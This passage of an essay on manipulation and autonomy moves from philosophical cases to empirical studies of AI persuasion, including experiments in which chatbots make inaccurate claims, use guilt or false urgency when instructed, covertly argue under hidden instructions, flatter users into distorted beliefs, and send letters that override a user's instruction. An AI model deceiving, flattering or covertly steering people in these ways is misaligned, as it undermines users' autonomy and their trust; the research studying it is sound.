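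James Stacey Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, uses the pair to introduce what he calls the Standard View, which he rejects. On this view, a person does not decide autonomously if she is ignorant of a deal-breaker, a fact that would have changed her mind. The argument starts from the version in which Candace hides the history, where Courtney plausibly does not agree autonomously. If Courtney's autonomy depends only on her own state of mind, and that state is the same when neither woman knows the history, then she does not agree autonomously in that version either. Candace is blameless in the second version, but on this argument her blamelessness has no bearing on Courtney's autonomy.

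Sarah Buss gives a reason to accept this, even though she doubts that deception is chiefly a wrong against autonomy. Courtney decided to store skis with no connection to a dictator, but the skis she is storing have one, so there is "an obvious sense" in which she never authorised what she is doing. Gerald Dworkin thought this was the strongest reason to deny that a deceived person's decision is her own, and he saw that it also applies to people who are simply mistaken.

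Taylor replies with the story of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland and knew raccoons only from Disney cartoons. He thought they were the size of chipmunks, so when he met some ordinary ones in America, he took them for monsters and called the police. He would not have called if he had known how big raccoons are, so the Standard View implies that he did not call autonomously. Taylor objects that whether Seamus directed himself depends on facts about Seamus, not on the size of raccoons.

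He gives other counterexamples. A Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion because she believes the Bible forbids it, and a Catholic accepts one because he believes it does not. At least one of them is wrong, but both seem to decide autonomously. A deal-breaker can also be the existence of a better alternative. Suppose a man agrees to go out with Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he prefers, would have said yes. If not knowing this removes his autonomy, hardly anyone chooses autonomously, because people miss better options all the time.

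For Taylor, deception removes autonomy because it puts someone else in control. He imagines a patient who will not take any blood-pressure drug with sexual side effects, and three doctors who might prescribe him one:

- A lying doctor knows about the side effects and denies them so that he will take the drug. The decision is really hers, so he is not autonomous.
- A mistaken doctor says the same things and believes them. He remains autonomous.
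- A lazy doctor hands him a printed list that happens to omit the side effects. She knows about them and can't be bothered to say so, but she doesn't care whether he takes the drug and would answer truthfully if he asked. He remains autonomous, because she has not decided what he will do.

The raccoon example alone does not establish Taylor's view. The lying doctor's plan is as external to her patient as a raccoon's size is to Seamus, yet Taylor accepts that the plan affects the patient's autonomy. He explains that outside facts can bear on a person's autonomy only if they concern that person's mental states, as the lying doctor's plan does. But the lazy doctor's knowledge also concerns what the patient believes, and Taylor says it does not reduce the patient's autonomy. His view rests on the idea that autonomy depends on who directs a decision, which defenders of the Standard View can dispute.

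Each side has identified a reason to value self-government. A captain with a faulty compass still steers his ship, even if he lands at the wrong port. If the mate has hidden a magnet beside the compass because he has cargo to sell at that port, it is natural to say that the mate chose it, which favours Taylor. But the captain has missed his destination in both cases, and someone who values self-government because it helps people achieve their aims will think he has lost something in both.

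Taylor can account for part of this loss because he separates autonomy from consent. He imagines a woman whose religion forbids cutting human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy, believing that the surgeon will only put a tube down her throat. Taylor says that she decided autonomously but did not consent to the incision. Courtney likewise doesn't consent to storing Stalin's skis in either version, whatever Candace knows, so she can presumably ask Candace to take them back. Conversely, if Jenny lies about Jack to get the man to go out with Jill, he consents to the date, since he is right about Jill, but not autonomously.

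### Frankfurt on where desires come from

Harry Frankfurt would ask whether Courtney endorses her wish to do Candace a favour, not whether someone is controlling her. She presumably does, so by his test the wish is her own whether or not Candace is hiding something.

Frankfurt starts from the fact that nobody creates her own character from nothing. If a person's desires can be her own despite that, he sees no reason why it should matter whether natural forces or another person's designs produced them. Suppose a fever cures a timid man of his fear of heights, and he is delighted and takes up climbing. Now suppose a stage hypnotist cured him instead, as a private joke. If he is equally delighted, it is hard to see why his boldness should be less his own, even if he has every right to be angry with the hypnotist.

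Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) also doesn't depend on the manipulator being human, though it addresses a different question. Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if he is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done anything else. He allows Black to be replaced with a machine, or with "natural forces involving no will or design at all". Since Black never acts, the example can't show that the origin of a desire is irrelevant. It does bring out a disagreement with Garnett, for whom it matters a great deal whether a person or a natural force has this power over Jones.

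### Sweet Sally and the goddess Diana

Frankfurt's view is hardest to accept when a manipulator replaces someone's whole character. De Marco and Cyr discuss an example from Alfred Mele in which Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately trained himself to enjoy it without reservation. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. By Frankfurt's test, the desire is as much her own as Chuck's is his. Many people nevertheless think that Chuck is responsible when he murders someone, but that Sally is not responsible for killing her neighbour.

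Philosophers use such cases in manipulation arguments, which concern free will in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could be free and responsible in such a universe, and incompatibilists deny it. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows all the laws and facts she needs, and creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

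1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible.
2. There is no significant difference between his origin and that of any normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

A compatibilist can deny the first step, as Frankfurt's view suggests, or look for a difference that would refute the second. Ernie's counterpart, Bernie, is exactly like him except that Bernie's zygote came about in the ordinary way. If Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, it must be because of Diana's plan, since nothing else distinguishes them. De Marco and Cyr call views that give this explanation "manipulator-focused." The main rivals to these views are bypassing views, which say that Sally is not responsible because her new values bypassed her capacity to assess and endorse values for herself.

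Neither kind of view explains every case. Natalie undergoes the same change as Sally, but an electromagnetic storm over her house causes it. A bypassing view treats the two women alike, which seems right. A manipulator-focused view has trouble excusing Natalie, though its defenders are often content not to excuse her. But nothing bypassed Ernie's capacities, so only a manipulator-focused view can explain why he might be less responsible than Bernie.

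Gideon Yaffe suggests a less mysterious reason why a manipulator could matter. He compares a boy whose captor raises him in a dark room, to make him too docile to oppose a certain monarch, with a boy who is confined and conditioned in the same way by bad luck. If the unlucky boy starts to become rebellious, he will grow up a rebel, but the captor tracks the captive's development and would correct any such change, so fewer lives are open to the captive. De Marco and Cyr object that Sally seems just as unfree if the psychologists die the moment they finish, although they concede that very powerful manipulators could have done all the necessary correcting in advance. Yaffe accepts that this kind of tracking can happen without an intention, so if he is right, the danger lies in the tracking, which manipulators usually do but other things can do too.

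These arguments concern what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's mind. Irving's tactics, by contrast, work on Tonya because she keeps her existing character, including her loyalty to her friends and her fear of letting people down. Even if Sally's case proves that global manipulation destroys freedom, it does not follow that a guilt trip partly destroys it. The encyclopedia raises this possibility but notes that few people have explored the connection. Andrei Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that someone under direct manipulation does not exercise agency at all, which would make such cases even less like Tonya's.

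In a milder, more everyday case from Mele, Carl has promised himself not to snack for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl also gets similar urges on his own, and Mele finds it implausible that his responsibility for a snack depends on whether the manipulator caused the urge. That seems correct, but it settles only whether Carl is responsible for the snacks. He can admit that he should have resisted and still object to someone tampering with his resolve.

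### Invading and vitiating

Philip Pettit, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), distinguishes obstacles that invade a person's freedom from obstacles that merely vitiate it, reducing what she can do without imposing anyone's will on her. A fuel shortage vitiates a woman's freedom to drive to the city centre, because it stops her driving anywhere but nobody has decided that she should stay at home. If her husband hides the car keys whenever she plans to go there, he invades her freedom, because he replaces her will about where she goes with his own. A threat can also invade a choice by making an option worse, and deception can do so by misrepresenting an option.

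Pettit is concerned with whose will is in control, not only with whether someone blocks a choice. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until a day after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts him on his own instructions, so she does not dominate him.

Pettit's distinction between invading and vitiating freedom fits the skis example well. Candace's silence invades Courtney's freedom, while their shared ignorance only vitiates it. Courtney is worse placed to choose in both versions, but different things have happened to her. Pettit regards invasion as the special concern of a theory of freedom. That does not make it the greater loss, since an illness that confines someone to bed for years closes off far more options than most lies do.

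### What people say when someone planned it

Psychologists have tested whether a manipulator's intention changes how people judge the person being manipulated. In *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015), 78 American adults read about hungry industrial workers who raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. The government has caused the hunger by destroying farm machinery and burning food stores. Some participants read that it did this to provoke the attack, and the others read that it did so by accident. The workers know nothing of any plan in either version. Participants who read that the government had planned the attack agreed less that the workers should be blamed, with an average rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32 in the other group.

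A government that starts fires on purpose may seem different in other ways, so a further study with 334 people kept the government's plan and actions the same. The government always meant the workers to attack one particular village, but in one version they attacked a different one. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they did what the government planned and 4.27 when they did not. This small difference only just reached statistical significance, but the larger effect of planning reappeared in later studies. In the last of these, with 300 people and four stories, blame averaged 4.20 with a plan and 5.15 without. With a plan, participants also agreed more that the manipulator "made" the others act, although they did not think the situation itself had more influence.

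Those studies asked about blame and causation. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, also asked about free will, in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their six stories, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops something into a coffee cup below. This leads a businessman to jump up and knock over a table, which kills a man. Each experiment changed the tourist's part, the businessman's part or both. The businessman's rating did not depend significantly on whether a person or, say, a pigeon dropped the object, whether the tourist dropped it deliberately, or whether he foresaw what the businessman would do.

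Three other changes did lower the businessman's rating on a combined measure of responsibility, free will, blame and causation. The table shows only the average free will ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the versions in which he meant to kill Cedric.

| Change in the tourist's part | Free will before the change | Free will after the change |
|---|---|---|
| He intends the businessman's action and does not merely foresee it | 5.81 | 5.34 |
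| He intends the death as well and does not merely foresee it | 5.43 | 4.72 |
| He uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill, when before he only changed the circumstances | 5.23 | 2.78 |

The tourist intends Cedric's death both with and without the drug, so the large drop in the last row comes from his method. People seem to care more about whether someone tampers with a man's mind than whether someone wants him to act.

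Even the small drops in responsibility may have little to do with control. Murray and Lombrozo found that the tourist's responsibility also fell when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. In the experiments on intention, the tourist's intentions reduced the businessman's responsibility about as much as the businessman's reduced the tourist's. People may simply hold someone less responsible when another person in the chain also has intentions. Only tampering with the businessman's mind reduced his responsibility clearly more than his part in the death reduced the tourist's.

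The experiments leave out the most useful comparison, a case in which the drug falls into the coffee by accident. However, Murray and Lombrozo report a 2013 study by Adam Feltz in which a brain tumour reduced people's judgements of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. This suggests that people give weight to the presence of a manipulator even when both causes act directly on the brain. *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Matthew Taylor and Heather Maranges, 2020) reports three related experiments in which a substantial number of participants did not hold agents responsible if those agents had been manipulated in the past.

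These results matter to anyone who appeals to what people ordinarily think. Murray and Lombrozo argue that they create a problem for manipulation arguments, because people deny a manipulated killer's responsibility only when the manipulator has bypassed his reasoning, and determinism as such does not bypass anyone's reasoning. The results also count against any claim that everyone shares Frankfurt's indifference to manipulators.

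These findings can't show that people's judgements are right, and they provide little evidence about autonomy. Participants judged killers, and someone can be less to blame for a killing without being any less self-governing, for instance because he was starving. No participant judged a woman who had stored the wrong skis or stayed in the wrong city. Murray and Lombrozo favour one explanation that does give the judgements a rational basis. If someone intends an outcome, it would probably have come about even if circumstances had been slightly different, because he would have found another way. That is close to Yaffe's point about the captor. But in Phillips and Shaw's stories the workers face the same hunger whether or not anyone planned it, so it is debatable whether planning reduces their control over what they do.

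### What intention changes

Intention might affect whether a person has lost autonomy, whether someone has wronged her, or who is responsible for what happened. The arguments support a different conclusion about each.

The case for making intention a condition of losing autonomy is weak. Nobody wanted Natalie to have the values she wakes up with, but it would be strange to say that she governs herself while Sally, with the same values and the same gap in her history, does not. Seamus's case doesn't support the requirement, because he had a false belief but kept his own character and his ability to find out about raccoons. It does show that a mistake alone is not enough to reduce autonomy, so anyone who drops the requirement of intention needs another test, such as whether the influence has damaged a person's ability to notice and correct what has happened to her. Garnett would still say that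 only subjection to another's will reduces autonomy, but he would then need another name for what the storm did to Natalie.

Intention does make a loss more likely and harder to escape, because someone who intends it can adjust to the victim's resistance. If a pensioner doubts a con man, he can ring back with a better story, whereas a baseless rumour about her bank may die out if she doubts it. A newsfeed that keeps trying new material until a user responds adjusts in the same way, whether or not an algorithm can intend anything.

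Intention matters much more to the wrong done. Courtney has the same skis in her attic in both versions, but Candace used her friend's trust to get free storage only in the version where she kept quiet. People can also wrong one another without intending to control anyone. The lazy doctor wrongs her patient because she owes him the truth about his medicine. But he can't complain that she used his judgement to get her own way. Renzo treats that complaint as central to manipulation, and neither a storm nor a rumour could give anyone grounds for it.

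People are often responsible for effects they did not intend. The lazy doctor is, and participants in Phillips and Shaw's study blamed even a government that had burned its food stores by mistake, rating its blame at 5.05, compared with 6.27 for a government that did it on purpose. Blaming one party more also does not require blaming the other less. Phillips and Shaw tested whether people blamed the manipulated person less because they thought badly of the manipulator, and found that this did not explain the reduction. Carl can therefore be fully responsible for his nine snacks without making the manipulator any less responsible for the messages.

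An influence can also begin innocently and become a wrong later. Suppose neither woman knew that Stalin had worn the skis, and a month later Candace finds a photograph of him wearing them. Courtney still has the skis in her attic and still doesn't know about their past. But if Candace now says nothing because she has nowhere else to keep them, she is doing to Courtney what Candace in the earlier case did from the start.

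## What studies of AI persuasion show

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people give an opinion, talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes and then give their opinion again. This method can detect deliberate influence that works at once, like Irving's lie about the job. It would miss influence that builds up over months. It also reveals little about unintended influence, because the researchers give the chatbot its goal. Researchers have looked for these other kinds of influence by studying ordinary conversations and longer use, but those studies have weaknesses too.

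### One conversation with a persuader

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation meant to persuade them, held with one of 19 large language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written.

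The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Sending whichever of 12 or more possible replies another model predicted would persuade best (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
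| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, and not just to be as persuasive as it could | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The last figure is surprisingly small, given how much of the worry about online influence concerns messages tailored to one person's weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, although the much larger British experiments did. But the models in the British experiments were given only a participant's opinion, her explanation of it and, in some versions, details such as her age and party. That is far less information than an assistant could draw on after two years of conversations about someone's marriage.

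Factual claims mattered most for persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran similar experiments during election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes one in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100. Most voters presumably had firmer views about Harris and Trump than about the average policy, and an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced a double-digit change.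 Of 27 tactics the models used, supplying facts was again among the strongest predictors of success.

People can supply facts too, but more slowly. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

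Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that the versions of an AI model that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

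An experiment that measured only opinions would therefore miss much of what happened. It is also harder to say what the signers lost, if anything, because the number of signatures doesn't show why people signed. Someone who has long opposed nuclear weapons and finally signs a petition against them may be acting more fully on her own values, much as Tonya did when Irving helped her keep her resolve. Or she may have signed because the model made it awkward to stop.

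### Facts, true and false

A model that changes someone's mind by giving reasons looks more like a rational persuader than a manipulator. Whether it is a rational persuader depends on why making many claims persuades people. In the experiment with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

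On either of the first two explanations, the listener responds to reasons, as Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion requires. On the last, the length of the list impresses her, and a persuader who knows this can exploit it without saying anything false. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could help distinguish them by adding true but irrelevant claims to some conversations. If the irrelevant claims persuaded listeners as well as relevant ones did, it would be hard to say that the listeners were weighing evidence.

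The models also argued for only one side. Breakey would count this as manipulation if they suppressed important evidence and the listener had no compelling reason to expect the omission. The voters in the election experiments had such a reason, because they knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Someone who asks her usual chatbot about a tax proposal may not know it is arguing for one side. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

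The information was often unreliable. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British experiments were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but 62% when the researchers told it to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. In the later experiment with debaters, whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

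This is an unusual form of deception, because nobody told most of these models to lie. When the researchers instructed one to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

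If so, the theories discussed earlier lead to different conclusions. On the usual definition, a false claim that nobody intended is not deception. It also does not clearly meet Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation, because its falsehood is not what makes it persuasive. Graff's view covers it more easily, since the risk of misleading people is predictable and a developer could choose other settings. A campaign that had read these results and still chose the most persuasive settings would also be reckless in Baron's sense, even if it had asked only for facts.

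### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports an experiment that tests for manipulation itself. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They hold that an attempt to manipulate someone is always harmful as a process, because it does not respect her autonomy, and that it may also have a harmful outcome if it succeeds.

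The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Each considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional food supplements. One group talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push a particular answer using manipulative tactics. For another group, the model had the same sort of goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

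The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

Using more tactics did not reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, both versions of the model generally changed people's views more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. The instructions to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing preferences about investments and lead more people to switch supplements. However, the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences about supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more. These last results are correlations, and the researchers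 did not correct them for multiple comparisons.

It makes sense to measure tactics and success separately, because a failed attempt to manipulate someone can still be wrong. But neither measurement quite identifies successful manipulation. The counts of changed minds include people whom the model convinced with good arguments. The counts of tactics come from another AI model that looks for tactics such as appeals to fear, which on Noggle's account are not manipulative when the danger is real. A participant who moved her savings after a conversation that mentioned inflation could have been manipulated or persuaded by a good argument. The design also gives the model a goal in every conversation, so the results cannot show what happens when the model has none.

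### Conversations in which nobody set a goal

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations without reading them. Nobody had told the assistant to change anyone's mind. The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a user "disempowered":

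- It could distort her beliefs, for example if the assistant confirms that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
- It could distort her value judgements, for example if she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- It could distort her actions, for example if she sends a break-up message that the assistant wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs that a distortion had actually happened were less common, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the researchers found none for value judgements.

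In the conversations with a moderate or severe risk, users helped to create that risk, typically by asking for confirmation and building on it when they got it. Users who wanted scripts for romantic messages asked what to say, sent the answer and came back for the next one. The assistant most often distorted beliefs through flattering agreement and rarely invented things outright. People who gave feedback rated the risky conversations more favourably than average.

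No one in these cases plays the role of Irving. In many of them, the user picked the subject, asked for the verdict and liked it. A definition of manipulation that requires an aim would exclude these cases, and so would Garnett's account, unless someone at the company wanted the result. The researchers' own definition includes them because it depends on the state the user ends up in. That definition may be too broad in one respect, since it counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate. Taylor's example of Seamus and the raccoons suggests that a person can be mistaken without being any less autonomous.

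A test that relied on users' regret to tell whether they had lost something would miss some cases. Users did express regret in cases of distorted action, such as sending an unwelcome love letter, and some wrote of a message they had sent, "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory, such as that the police were following them, went on believing it, and conversations of that kind also received better ratings than average.

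The study has two large gaps, which the researchers acknowledge in part. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone acted on the advice or came back every night for a year. They also had no comparison group, and the man may have believed in the plot before he opened the chat. The results therefore show how often Claude encouraged such beliefs but provide much less evidence of how often it caused them.

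The favourable ratings also raise the worry that training a model on what users like could make flattery more common because it works, which is the condition Pepp and colleagues describe. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of the models that Anthropic uses to score possible replies during training. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

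### Assistants that lean towards one opinion

An assistant can also influence people while it helps them say what they think. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest one answer. The assistant changed what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

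*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, the change occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias made little difference. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

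Whether that word fits depends on where the lean came from. In these experiments the researchers introduced it deliberately, so somebody directed the influence. A model could acquire the same lean from its training data without anyone noticing, and the effect on a writer would presumably be the same. The experiments can therefore show how a lean affects people, whatever its source, but not how often ordinary assistants have one.

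*Reactive Writers* (2026) looks more closely at how people write with such an assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they never had the chance to accept or reject the others. A participant could sincerely endorse each sentence in her essay, and each would pass the tests that Frankfurt and Friedman propose, even if she would never have written such an essay on her own. The study does not establish cause and effect, but it suggests why asking people whether they agree with what they wrote is a poor way to detect this influence.

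Flattery gives too much weight to what a person wants now, but an assistant that remembers its users can also give too much weight to what they used to want. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied this second problem in an experiment with 360 people. One version of the assistant gave participants a letter that suspended an arrangement, although the instruction was to cancel it, and 75% of those who got this letter sent it. Eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel, so their letters did something they had not decided to do. The other cases are harder to judge, because the letter may have changed those participants' minds. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they did send followed the instruction.

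### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing sustained influence. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

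Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by one percentage point and the open conversations by 21. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was growing.

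The secret instructions fit Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation much better than the open conversation does, but they had far less effect. This is evidence against a common view that hidden AI influence is the most dangerous kind. People also partly noticed the hidden influence. They were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

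This is largely because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it connects with everyday topics such as work and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions to give it more chances to come up. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

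The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In the experiment with debaters, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, 0.36 would shrink to about 0.05, close to 0.034. The comparison is rough, because the countries and questions differed, but it suggests that the tenfold difference is partly due to when people answered.

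The experiment therefore gives good evidence that hidden instructions about one policy have little effect over eight weeks. It cannot test whether a hundred exposures have more than a hundred times the effect of one, or much less, because people who encountered the subject did so only a few times. It also provides little evidence about flattery, because a chatbot can tell someone that she is right in any conversation, whether it is about her sister, her boss or a spreadsheet.

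Research on that sort of everyday use has begun. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes 992 people who asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations or knew their survey answers came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. Someone can start confiding in an assistant within five days, but it would probably take longer for her to stop confiding in her friends.

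### Measuring lasting change, convergence and judgement

Several researchers have contacted participants again to see how much of the effect remained.

| Source | Conversation | Asked again after | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | A chatbot praised social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o argued about British politics | One month | 36–42% |
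| Vargiu and Nai | A chatbot supported a presidential candidate | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI argued about British policies | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People argued about the same policies | Five to ten months | 5%, too little to distinguish from none |

Most of the change disappears, which is reassuring if someone talks to an assistant only once. It is less reassuring if they consult it every day, because each conversation may renew the effect of the last.

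Average effects can also hide a change in how much people differ. Suppose half a town strongly supports a new road and the other half strongly opposes it. If everyone's chatbot gives the same balanced answer, supporters might move down ten points and opponents up ten. The town's average opinion would not change, but the two sides would be 20 points closer. This might be a welcome compromise, or it might mean that people who used to have their own reasons now share the chatbot's. To tell which, researchers would have to record people's reasons as well as their opinions.

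People can lose independent judgement without changing any opinion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. This alone doesn't show a loss of independent judgement, since it is often sensible to reconsider when someone disagrees. A better test is how people judge once the AI is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used this method with a simulated medical task. People who had done the task with a biased AI repeated its errors when they later did the task by themselves.

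A study that could detect all of these changes would have to be larger and much slower than a survey experiment. It might randomly assign whole colleges, because an influence on one student can spread to her friends. Students would all use the same assistant at some colleges, use assistants from different developers at others, and have no assistant at the rest. If opinions and reasons became more alike where everyone shared one assistant, but not where students used different ones, the shared assistant would be the likely cause.

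Before the study, students would record their opinions, their reasons, their plans, the people they turned to for advice, and the changes in themselves they would welcome. Recording these wishes in advance partly addresses the concern of Christman's critics that the influence that changes a person may also produce their approval of the change. A student who hoped in September to become less devout, and did so by June, has less to complain about than one who dreaded the same change.

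Every few months, the researchers would repeat these questions and give the students an unfamiliar, flawed argument to assess without help. At the end of the year, they would withdraw the assistants for a month and test everyone again. If opinions drifted back, that would suggest the influence had depended on continued exposure. If students no longer spotted flaws they would have spotted a year earlier, while students without an assistant still did, that would be evidence of lost judgement.

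Such a study would be difficult to run. Detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations would take roughly 13,600 people in each of two groups if researchers only compared them at the end. Earlier measurements would reduce that number, but assigning whole colleges would increase it. Developers replace their models every few months, and students who were supposed to have no assistant would probably use one anyway. It would also be wrong to give someone an assistant that researchers expected to damage her judgement. Researchers could instead compare ordinary assistants with versions that flatter less. This would at least show whether reducing flattery, which developers could do now, leaves people better able to think for themselves.

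## How AI influence is judged in law and in model testing

Lawmakers have had to write rules on AI influence without the evidence that a year-long experiment on whole colleges would provide. Two European Union laws now apply to it, and they start from different models. The AI Act bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for harm that their own design may do to society, whether or not they have manipulated anyone. AI developers' own policies mostly follow the manipulation model.

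### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans a practice only if it meets four conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explained in 2025:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
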